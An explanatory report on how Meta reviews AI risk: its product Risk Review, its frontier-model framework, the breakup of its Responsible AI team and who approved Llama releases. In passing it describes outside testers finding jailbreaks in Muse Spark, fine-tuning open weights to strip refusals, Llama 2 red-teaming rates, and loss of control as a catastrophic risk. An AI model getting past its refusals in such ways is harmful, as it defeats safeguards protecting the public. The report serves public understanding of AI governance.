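# Who Reviews AI Risk Inside Meta: The Responsible AI Team, Llama Release Decisions and Automated Risk Review

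## Two kinds of risk review at Meta

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write prose or computer code. One of them powers Meta AI, the assistant inside the company's apps. Before Meta releases a new model or app feature to the public, its staff check what harm it could do. Since 2022, the company has repeatedly changed who does these checks and who can approve a launch.

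Meta has two separate processes for reviewing risk. Risk Review covers changes to Meta's products, tens of thousands of them a year. The model risk assessment examines how a handful of the company's most capable AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. News reports tend to call both "risk assessment", and much commentary on Meta confuses the two.

### Llama and open weights

Meta became a major name in language models with Llama. It released the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on a Friday in late February 2023, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). The following Monday, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, led by Ahmad Al-Dahle and reporting to Chris Cox. The group went on to build Meta AI and later Llama models.

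Meta built the Llama family around open weights. A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds to input. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run the model on their own machines.

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still add a filter, block an abusive user or withdraw the model after launch. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how outside specialists found a handful of working jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch, and it could continue patching afterwards.

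None of this works once the weights are out. Meta can take down its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, and the filters and monitoring on its servers don't cover them. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, known as fine-tuning, to weaken or remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Meta's testers left malicious fine-tuning out of the Muse Spark assessment because they assumed a user without access to the weights, which would be false for an open-weight release. A bad decision about a closed model can do harm, but Meta can correct it, which it cannot do after releasing the weights.

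Muse Spark was the first release from Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the company's newest AI division. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as proprietary and a break from Llama. But Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open source models, so Meta still faces the problem of irreversible release.

### Risk Review: the check on product changes

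Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, leads the organization at the center of this process. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, he describes the review as a check for privacy, safety and security problems, and for legal compliance, that teams complete before releasing a new product or feature. Reviewers might ask whether a feature needs extra protection for sensitive data, or what controls its users should have. Protti says Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed each month, or about 21,600 a year.

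Risk Review grew out of an older, narrower Privacy Review, a kind of check that Meta must carry out under orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Meta described the earlier process on an older, undated page about its privacy work. Internal specialists from legal, policy and other teams examined a project and decided what had to change before launch. If they could not agree, the question went to central leadership and, if necessary, to the chief executive. A technical review then verified that the engineers had built the required protections.

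A review therefore produced a decision with conditions attached, plus a check that the team had met them. It still does, but the process has changed. Meta now keeps hundreds of standing requirements, for instance that a product must delete a user's data within a certain period when the user asks, and each product team applies those that fit its project. Protti writes that in most cases AI makes a first pass, while human experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact problems. When an AI product is too new for any existing requirement to cover it, it goes to senior specialists, whose decisions become requirements for later products.

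Accounts differ on how much human judgment remains in this arrangement. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, based on leaked documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions.

### The model risk assessment: the check for catastrophe

The second process is based on a safety framework, a document in which an AI developer commits to testing its strongest models for certain dangers and states what it will do if it finds them. Framework adherence means that the company keeps these commitments, whether or not they are strict enough.

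Meta (2025) published the first version of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, in line with international safety commitments it had signed the previous May. The second version followed on 8 April 2026. Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its standards would apply to all its frontier models (those at or near the leading edge of capability), whether it released their weights, sold access or kept them closed.

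The scope is narrow on purpose. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the current version, a danger counts only if it meets four conditions:

- Meta's staff can describe a plausible path to it and simulate part of that path.
- The harm would be large-scale and devastating.
- Nobody could bring it about in the same way today without general-purpose AI.
- The damage would be immediate or beyond remedy.

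The framework currently covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, by which Meta means that humans permanently lose the ability to direct, contain or shut down a powerful AI system. Meta's other safety processes handle harms that build up slowly or could be partly repaired. Bad advice from a chatbot to a teenager would presumably fall outside the framework, even if it seriously harmed the teenager.

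The work begins while the model is still in development. Staff compare it with similar models and develop threat scenarios with experts, some of them from outside the company. In one scenario, a small group of people with little training uses the model to get through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The testers then usually try the model without its safeguards to learn the worst it could contribute. Based on the results, Meta assigns one of three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical. Meta bases its decision to deploy on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. It may release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

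Meta publishes the outcome in a preparedness report, which describes the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for deployment. The report for Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long. In it, Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological threats before safeguards, and moderate or lower after them. Meta has since published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that reasons for longer, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on a later release. Each of these long reports covers a single model, while Meta's other kind of review produces 1,800 short decisions a month.

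In its current framework, Meta mentions a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, alongside the duties of the people who oversee frontier models. A model intended for Meta AI therefore probably goes through both processes, with one set of staff asking whether it could help someone build a weapon and another asking how the product around it handles people's data. Meta doesn't say in that passage which review comes first, or whether a refusal in one would bind the other.

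The two kinds of review also share vocabulary. NPR listed "AI safety" among the sensitive areas where Meta was considering automated reviews, but did not say whether that included testing frontier models for catastrophic risks. Its examples were changes to algorithms, new safety features and new rules for sharing content, which are all product changes. The 90% figure is therefore not evidence about how Meta tests whether a model could help with biological weapons.

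### Testing, advising and approving

Both processes involve three roles that news reports often treat as one. Testers run experiments or examine the design, and record what they find. Advisers raise objections, interpret the law or suggest safeguards. Whoever holds release authority can approve, delay or refuse a release.

For Muse Spark, Meta assigned the roles fairly clearly. MSL's preparedness, red teaming and alignment team and an AI security team wrote the preparedness report (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Apollo Research, an outside organization, ran its own tests. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff consulted throughout with the two executives who made the decisions, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The 2025 framework had given the power of approval to "a leadership team" without naming its members.

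In the old Privacy Review, by contrast, the specialists who examined a project also largely decided what had to change in it. NPR reported that a product update could not go out to users until risk assessors had approved it. When Meta reduces these reviewers' role, it may be removing their power to block a release as well as their advice.

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) quotes the team's founder, Margaret Stewart, as saying its purpose was to help product teams "proactively surface and address potential harms", which describes an advisory role. The Responsible AI team, Meta's central group for fairness, safety and accountability in AI, was a separate body, and Meta dispersed its members in November 2023. Most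 of them moved to the generative AI organization, and Meta said they would continue to support its work on responsible AI (Reuters, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team*, 2023).

Closing an advisory team does not in itself change who may approve a launch, but it can make the approvals worse, because an executive can only weigh a danger that someone has pointed out. A company can also keep all its testers but give the final decision to someone with a launch date to meet, a change that would not show up in staff numbers.

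### Changes from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta disbands the Responsible Innovation team | Taylor |
| February 2023 | Meta forms a product group for generative AI | Axios |
| November 2023 | Meta disperses the Responsible AI team | Reuters |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes the Frontier AI Framework | Meta |
| April–May 2025 | Meta expands the automation of product risk reviews | NPR |
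| Mid-2025 | Meta forms Meta Superintelligence Labs | Ars Technica |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts jobs in its risk organization | Press reports |
| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark and publishes the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Meta |

### What the evidence consists of

Almost everything the public knows about these changes comes from Meta itself or from people who leaked its papers.

The published frameworks are good evidence of what Meta has promised and which posts hold authority on paper, but not of whether anyone kept the promises. Preparedness reports are better evidence of that because they describe tests Meta ran on a particular model. However, the teams that tested Muse Spark also wrote the report on it, and they withheld some details, including the full set of chemical and biological safeguards, saying that disclosure would weaken the protection.

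Company statements establish dates and give the official reasons. When Meta dispersed the Responsible AI team, for example, its spokesperson told Reuters that the company wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products. That may well have been the motive, but the statement doesn't show whether they had more or less influence after the move. Figures such as the 1,800 reviews a month are also Meta's own, and the number of reviews doesn't show how careful they were.

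Leaked memos have the opposite strength, because employees wrote them for colleagues. But a slide about a new procedure records a plan, which may have changed before anyone carried it out. When the company replies in detail, facts that both the leak and the reply support are fairly safe. After NPR's story, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and insisted that humans were still in control. Yet *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that he confirmed that product teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an automated "instant decision". The rest of NPR's account depends on its documents and on former and current employees, several of whom spoke anonymously.

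Court records can include internal e-mails that Meta had to hand over and sworn testimony from its managers, so they are harder to dismiss than a press statement. But lawyers ask for what their case needs, so a copyright suit such as *Kadrey v. Meta*, which authors brought over the books used to train Llama, reveals a great deal about training data and may cover the approval of a release only in passing.

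## The breakup of the Responsible AI team in November 2023

### The precedent: Responsible Innovation

Fourteen months before Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, it disbanded the smaller Responsible Innovation team and defended the decision in much the same way. Stewart, who founded that team in 2018, compared it in *Breadth & depth* (2021) to a general practitioner, who sees patients early and refers them to specialists as needed. Product teams came to its office hours or workshops while still designing a product. Its staff, whose backgrounds included anthropology, civil rights and ethics, helped them work out who might misuse the product or be harmed by it. Early in the pandemic, for instance, they asked teams building COVID-19 features to consider whether profiteers could exploit those features. Other teams, such as those for privacy and safety, reviewed products before launch.

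In July 2022 Meta reported its first revenue decline since going public, and Zuckerberg said that teams would shrink, as Taylor recounts. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team that September. It expected most of the team's members to find other work inside the company but did not guarantee them jobs. Spokesman Eric Porterfield told the Wall Street Journal that Meta would rather spend the resources on more issue-specific teams, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*. He also claimed, in a statement quoted in CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, that more people were working on responsible innovation inside product teams than two years earlier, though an outsider would need headcounts to check that.

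Zvika Krieger, who had led the team, left Meta earlier in 2022, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. He attributed the closure to money. He told Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*, that such teams have to do more to show their impact when budgets tighten, and he pointed out that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation. Hemant Taneja, a venture capitalist who chairs Responsible Innovation Labs, was more critical and thought Meta's whole effort had been reactive from the start.

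Krieger's explanation fits the kind of work the team did. If a workshop persuades engineers to drop a dangerous feature, the harm never happens, so nobody can include it in a quarterly report the way a moderation team can include the number of hateful posts it removed.

### How the Responsible AI team began

Reports date the Responsible AI team to either 2018 or 2020, depending on which group they count. The fullest history is *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, by a journalist at MIT Technology Review (Hao, 2021). It describes how Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built some of Facebook's first algorithms for targeting content at users, set up the five-person Society and AI Lab in April 2018. This was just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2020 the lab merged with a data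 privacy team, and the combined group took the name Responsible AI.

Its early members planned to write guidelines for product teams first. They hoped the lab would eventually become the central hub that evaluated AI projects and stopped the ones that broke the guidelines, which would have given it a form of release authority. But former employees told Hao that the lab struggled to win money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of its ideas were not carried out.

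In September 2018, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela about the lab's work for the first time. Donald Trump and other Republicans were accusing Facebook of suppressing conservatives, and Zuckerberg wanted to know how to remove bias from the models that moderated content. After the meeting, the team got more staff and a bigger budget, and bias became its priority. Hao argued that this focus suited a company that feared regulation and left the team with no mandate over the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. Facebook rejected her account of its motives and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Her account of those motives is partly inference, but the narrow mandate is better established, because Quiñonero Candela told her that other teams were responsible for misinformation in content ranking.

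### What its tools did

The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, which grew out of a bias-measuring tool that Isabel Kloumann, a founding member, had brought with her. Kloumann and Tannen (2021) explain in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* that engineers use it to compare how well a model, or the human-labelled data behind it, performs for different groups of people. An overall average can hide these differences. Suppose a speech-recognition model gets 95% of words right for speakers with one accent, who make up four fifths of users, and 80% for everyone else. Its average is 92%, and the 15-point gap appears only when the groups are compared.

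Whether that gap counts as unfair depends on the definition. Hao reports that Fairness Flow offered engineers four definitions, including equal accuracy for every accent and a minimum accuracy that every accent must reach. The invented model above fails the first test but passes the second if the minimum is 75%. The team wrote guidance on which definition suited which situation, but nobody enforced it. In 2021, the teams behind the news feed, advertising and other products did not have to run the tests. Kloumann and Tannen add that the tool could not analyze every type of model and could only diagnose a problem, so people still had to decide what to do about it.

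Another part of the company did stop launches, according to a former researcher. The researcher told Hao that the policy team under Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy, blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Kaplan's team took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. Under Responsible AI's later guidance, by contrast, a fair model would flag more posts from one side if that side posted more misinformation. Many such disputes predate Fairness Flow. Kaplan's spokesperson denied a pattern of interference but declined to discuss this kind of case on the record.

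### Five pillars, several teams

In June 2021 Facebook (2021) set out what it called its five pillars of responsible AI:

- privacy and security
- fairness and inclusion
- robustness and safety
- transparency and control
- accountability and governance

Much of this work belonged to teams other than Responsible AI. Privacy Review, for example, covered most of the first pillar. Responsible AI was part of the company's AI organization and did both research and consulting. Its staff advised on the fairness of particular products and were working with product teams on model cards, which are short standardized documents on what a model does and how it performs. They had also developed a way to grade a product's progress on fairness, and product teams within the AI organization were starting to include those grades in their goals.

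Near the end of the post, Facebook said the team had begun to develop an impact assessment specifically for AI, which it hoped would "complement our existing launch review processes". The assessment was still a plan in 2021. If it had become compulsory, the team would have gained a regular place in launch decisions.

The team also worked on system cards, which explain whole systems, such as the one that orders the posts in an Instagram feed, in language outsiders can understand. By October 2023 Meta had published 22, and it added two more for its new text and image generators.

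### Decline before the breakup

Meta had already reorganized the team in June 2022, when Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, dissolved the central AI organization and divided its teams among the product groups. Responsible AI went to a group called Social Impact. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes that group's work as building tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform. The move put Responsible AI at some distance from the engineers who train models. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the AI organization, left the same month. Quiñonero Candela had left in 2021.

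Bosworth's announcement, published by Meta (2022), makes the company's case against central teams most clearly. He argued that a central team can build good technology and still fail at the "last mile", where a product team has to adopt it. His solution was to give product groups ownership of AI and require them to invest in advancing it as well as in maintaining existing systems. He did not explain how the argument applied to Responsible AI, whose main difficulty had been that product teams could ignore it.

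All figures for the team's size come from one Business Insider report. According to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost, Responsible AI Team Shrinks*, a summary written partly with AI tools, the team started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and had shrunk to an estimated 25 by autumn 2023. The numbers are therefore rough, but the decline is fairly well supported, because TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* also mentions layoffs among its members earlier that year. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* repeats Business Insider's description of a "shell of a team" with little autonomy and a good deal of bureaucracy.

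The team's purpose had also narrowed towards compliance. An insider quoted by Benzinga described the job as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti dated the change to 2022, under the technical lead Esteban Arcaute, and called it reasonable, though he admitted that not everyone on the team liked it.

Meta's yearly update on responsible AI, which Arcaute signed in January 2023 as the team's director, includes an example of legally driven work (Meta, 2023). Meta had built a Variance Reduction System for housing ads under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta's algorithms decide who within it sees the ad, and those viewers may be younger or whiter than the audience as a whole. The system regularly compares the two groups by age, gender and estimated race, using totals rather than data on individuals, and adjusts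 delivery when they differ too much.

Meta had agreed with the government to use this system, so unlike Fairness Flow, it did not depend on product teams' willingness to adopt it. Critics of the shift toward compliance had a point that the team's work had narrowed, but the legal duty made fairness work at Meta enforceable, which the team's guidelines had not been.

### November 2023

On 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) stated in a submission for the British government's AI Safety Summit that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which it broke up about four weeks later.

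The Information, a technology news site, broke the story after seeing an internal post. According to the summary of its report in The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, the employees who were not joining the generative AI organization would go to the AI infrastructure unit, and the change followed a series of earlier shakeups. Meta confirmed the change on Saturday 18 November in an emailed statement to Reuters (2023), saying the new arrangement would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". Porterfield had also talked about scaling when he defended the end of Responsible Innovation.

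Press accounts agreed on these facts but described the team differently. Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* called it the division "dedicated to regulating the safety" of Meta's AI projects during development and deployment, and described the breakup as part of Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", a run of layoffs and mergers. "Regulating" suggests that the team could forbid things, but Hao's reporting and Meta's own descriptions portray a group that built tools and gave advice. Most of the team's published work concerned bias and transparency in ranking, advertising and recognition systems rather than the dangers of large language models.

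Meta's statement to Reuters gave no headcount, so Business Insider's estimate of 25 is the closest available figure. Meta also never said publicly who would take over the team's duties, which included maintaining Fairness Flow, writing system cards and finishing the AI impact assessment, unless the team had already abandoned it. These tools mostly served the feeds and advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it was bringing staff closer to its core products, but most of them now worked on generative AI, and it is unclear whether anyone took over fairness work in the older systems, which billions of people still used every day.

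It is also unknown whether the team could ever have vetoed a Llama model. In its October submission, Meta said its approach to Llama was built partly on the team's work. Meta credited the tests on Llama 2, released that July, to various groups of employees, contractors and outside vendors. Neither statement shows that the team had authority over releases. Much of the alarm in November 2023 assumed that Meta had removed a check on its language models, but there is no public evidence that the team had served as one.

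### Where the people and the work went

Most of the team's leaders had left or changed roles before the breakup, and Meta named no successor to Arcaute when it announced the change. The press accounts do not mention his next post. Ordinary members are even harder to trace because the generative AI organization did not publish work under the old team's name.

Some of the methods had already spread. Meta released the two system cards for text and image generation with the products it announced at its developer conference that autumn, using a format it already had for recommendation systems. The five pillars survived as a slogan, which Meta's October submission called "core to our own development of AI for years". Documents like these can outlast a team fairly easily. The fairness consultations were more fragile because they relied on a group of specialists whom a product manager could find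 and call.

### Should reviewers sit inside product teams?

Meta's argument for dispersing the team is worth considering. A reviewer who works beside the engineers learns about a project while it is still easy to change. Many of the important choices in a language model concern training data and fine-tuning, and an outsider who arrives a week before launch can do little about either. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers both benefit from understanding each other's goals and constraints. Even ITPro, which called the team "more or less completely gutted", accepted that embedded staff could bring other voices into development.

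The team's own history partly supports this. It had a separate identity for five years, counting from the lab, and that separation made it easy to ignore. For much of that time, product teams were free to skip its tests.

The argument against embedding reviewers in product teams is that it gives them an incentive not to delay launches. Hao found that pay at Facebook depended on engagement and growth, and that employees whose performance reviews depended on finishing projects soon learned to drop the ones managers disliked. A reviewer who moves into a product team faces the same pressure, because any launch she delays is her own manager's, and that manager may write her performance review. Kompella himself did not think embedding was enough. He advised clients to involve ethics staff during development but also to keep a separate governance layer for risk, legal and compliance oversight.

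*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* proposes that a central group makes sense while a technology is new, and that business units can take over once they have the experience. Mike Schroepfer, Bosworth's predecessor as chief technology officer, had made a similar argument to Hao in defence of Responsible AI. He said Facebook created a dedicated team when an area was important, urgent and poorly defined, and still needed that team later to keep up with the latest research. By that standard, November 2023 was an odd time to disperse such a team. Fairness in advertising may have matured enough for product teams to manage, but the safety of generative AI had not. Meta had formed the generative AI product group only nine months earlier, and the field had few agreed tests for what such models could do.

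Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested a different reason to TechTarget. He thought Meta might have expected to need people who could follow the law more than it needed internal ethical advice, since an American executive order had just come out and European legislation was on the way. This would fit the turn towards compliance, but he was speculating.

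### What studies of ethics staff found

Two studies of people in these jobs help test the arguments, although neither was designed to evaluate Meta's reorganization. Both are qualitative, so they can identify obstacles and show how these work, but can't measure how common the obstacles are across the industry.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on semi-structured interviews with industry practitioners, with a focus on major companies that develop or use AI. The researchers asked which organizational structures helped or hindered responsible AI work, what structures people wanted in future, and how a company could make the change. The study covers both culture and structure, which is useful in a debate about which team people belong to. Moving a specialist to another group changes the structure at once, but the new colleagues may have no more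 reason to listen than the old ones did. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later looked at Quiñonero Candela's documentation for Hao and found it "oddly removed" from the problems Facebook caused.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Smart and Christin (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers have to win support for new practices inside their companies. The study found gaps between policies, practices and outcomes. A company could have a sound policy that its staff did not follow, or staff could follow the policy without much effect on the product. Facebook's unenforced fairness guidance in 2021 looks like an example of a policy that staff did not follow.

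Workers had trouble getting ethics taken seriously in companies organized around product launches. Both arrangements open to Meta have this problem, since a central team has to persuade people with a launch date to slow down, while an embedded reviewer works to the same date. Ethics was also hard to quantify in companies that reward staff for meeting metrics. This may help explain why bias measurement did better at Facebook than the team's early ideas about polarization, since bias can be expressed as a numerical gap in accuracy between two groups.

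The finding most relevant to the breakup, from Ali and colleagues, is that people who raised ethics issues took on great personal risk, and more so if they came from marginalized backgrounds. A separate team can reduce this risk somewhat because its head can object in the team's name. Once the team is split up, each member has to object alone, to colleagues who want to ship. This is an inference, since the study does not compare dispersed staff with central teams, but the finding supports keeping the team independent more than it supports embedding its members in other teams.

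Meta did not say in its statement whether the people who moved in November 2023 kept a manager outside the product line to whom they could take a dispute. If they reported up the same chain as the engineers building Llama, an unresolved objection would have gone to the executives responsible for releasing the next model.

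## Who approved the Llama releases

Meta released four generations of Llama between February 2023 and April 2025. According to press accounts based on sources inside the company, Mark Zuckerberg made the final decision to release the first two. There is less public evidence of who approved the later models, although Meta tested them for more kinds of danger and had a written approval procedure by the time of Llama 4.

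### LLaMA, February 2023

The *LLaMA Model Card* names Meta's research lab FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) as the developer of the first model. Zuckerberg had hired Yann LeCun to run the lab in 2013. By the time of the model's release, LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and the main advocate of opening it to outsiders. He has since claimed that he agreed to build a language model only if it would be open source and free, according to Windows Central.

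The researchers did limited safety testing themselves. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, has a chapter on bias, toxicity and misinformation that reports results from four existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In one, the models continued about 100,000 prompts and an outside tool scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, the average score rose from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest. Another benchmark used questions designed to elicit false answers, and the largest model answered 57% truthfully. The chapter contains no tests on weapons or hacking. The researchers admitted that their evaluations were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

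Meta's lawyers and policy staff objected when the researchers asked permission to release the model, then called Genesis, five people familiar with the discussion told The New York Times (2023). They reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms after the 2016 election. They feared that people with bad intentions would use the code and that Meta would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators who were already watching the company.

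In late January 2023, Zuckerberg called executives to his office and told them he had decided to reorganize parts of Meta around AI. He wanted to launch something fast, and the researchers in Paris had a model nearly ready. The Times relied on anonymous sources and does not describe him formally approving the release. Still, its account makes it fairly clear that the legal and policy teams advised Zuckerberg and that he could overrule them. He may have decided on the release before anyone could test the finished models, because training continued until February, according to the model card.

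Meta may have been making a partial concession to the objectors when it gave LLaMA only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, although its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described this as "publicly releasing" the model. LeCun instead attributed the limits to the reaction to Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts that FAIR had opened to everyone three months earlier and withdrawn after three days of criticism. He wrote on X that people "threw vitriol at our face".

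The restriction lasted about a week. Then someone posted the entire package on the message board 4chan, users copied it to other sites, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta's executives could no longer enforce any agreement about who should have the model.

### Llama 2, July 2023

By summer, the generative AI group had taken over the work. Zuckerberg had formed the group from FAIR and other parts of the company, with Ahmad Al-Dahle in charge. Al-Dahle told Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that his job was to develop leading models and "put them in product at record speed".

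Meta still had not decided whether to give outsiders the weights. Developers who had tried the leaked model were writing to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, to ask for an open version. The leaders began holding weekly calls to discuss the question. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, wanted a wide release because outside developers would help improve the model faster and at lower cost. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something people were used to getting free, and what its legal position would be if somebody used the model for a hacking spree.

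Al-Dahle recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle". According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then made the final decision: "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023. Zuckerberg defended the choice in a Facebook post, arguing that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

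LeCun's statement is the strongest evidence of who held release authority for any Llama model, since he took part in the debate and spoke on the record. But he also had reasons to tell the story this way, because he had argued for the release and Llama was a success by the time Goldman's article appeared in November 2024. Goldman describes executives raising commercial and legal objections on the calls but does not mention a safety team with a vote or a veto.

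Testing had grown a great deal since February. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that more than 350 people took part in red teaming, from fields that included cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law and responsible AI. Some of them may well have belonged to the Responsible AI team, which still existed then, but the paper doesn't list their departments.

For each version of the model, the testers counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a response that violated the guidelines. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attacks and repairs, so a tester who had needed about 33 minutes per success at the start needed more than two hours by the end. The team also recorded prompts that had worked on earlier versions, and on average each new version resisted 90% of them.

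The paper covers the most serious dangers only briefly. Meta tested whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". The section on red teaming gives no scores for these tests and doesn't mention whether the mitigation would still work after a user fine-tuned the model.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the 350 testers when he defended the release in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). He also argued that the models were "quite stupid" and far from being able to think for themselves, an argument that becomes weaker as models improve.

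Later that year Meta told the British government that outsiders had also tested Llama 2, at the DEF CON hacker convention, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies. The convention took place in August, after Llama 2 was released, so its results could not have influenced the decision to release the model, though they could help Meta with later ones.

Clegg said in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) that the company did not automatically open its models. According to GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence*, Meta had dropped a plan for an open version of Voicebox, a system that reproduces human voices, a month before Llama 2 because it feared people would use it to deceive. The risk of misuse could therefore stop an open release, at least of a voice model that was less central to Meta's plans.

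In the same submission to the British government, Meta promised to restrict the unreleased weights of its frontier models to staff who needed them, partly "to reduce the risk of unapproved release". It listed the documents it had published with Llama 2, including the paper, a model card, a guide to responsible use and a list of prohibited uses. It did not explain whose approval a release required.

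### Llama 3, 2024

In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the same part of the company as the generative AI group, which put models into apps. LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle then all reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Pineau told Goldman that it made sense to place FAIR close to the apps because much of its research ended up in them.

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and larger ones in July. The April model card listed only Meta as the developer. *Open Source Is the Path Forward*, a blog post Zuckerberg published that July, presented open release as a way to gain a competitive edge. Because the chief executive had publicly committed to this strategy, a tester who found a problem in the next model would probably have needed strong evidence to stop its release. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation funds AI safety work, told Goldman that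 he did not oppose open models in general but thought it inappropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the red team as experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and integrity (Meta's word for work against abuse on its platforms), along with specialists in multilingual content. The red team therefore included responsible AI experts even after Meta had dispersed its Responsible AI team. Other experts tested for risks to children.

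The paper also reports two uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. They matter here mainly as evidence of who did the testing and what kind of result Meta was willing to rely on.

For the first study, on hacking, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using the internet and Llama 3 405B, the largest model. The researchers compared how many phases of each attack the volunteers completed and found "insignificant uplift" for both experts and novices. They did not publish the completion rates.

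This result is hard to interpret because all the volunteers worked without the model first. They may have learned from the first challenge, which would make the model look more useful than it was. They may also have been tired by the second challenge or found it slightly harder, which would hide a real benefit. The researchers could have separated these effects by having half the volunteers start with the model.

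The second study, on chemical and biological weapons, had a better design because it used separate control teams. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use the internet. The rest also had Llama 3 models with web search, tools for running code, and a preloaded library of hundreds of scientific papers.

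Specialists then scored each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection. They used a Delphi process, revising their judgements over several rounds to reduce individual bias. The researchers found no significant uplift overall, or when they analysed the 70B and 405B models or the chemical and biological scenarios separately. They concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried "a low risk" of making such attacks more likely.

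The account of the study omits the number of teams and the size of the difference between them. This is a serious omission because even a sizeable difference can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose the control teams averaged 50 points out of 100 and the Llama teams 58, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −2 to 18. The researchers could correctly report no significant uplift, yet the data would be compatible with an 18-point improvement. They say that they ran a preliminary study and a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants they needed) and that the sample was large enough, but outsiders can't check this without the figures.

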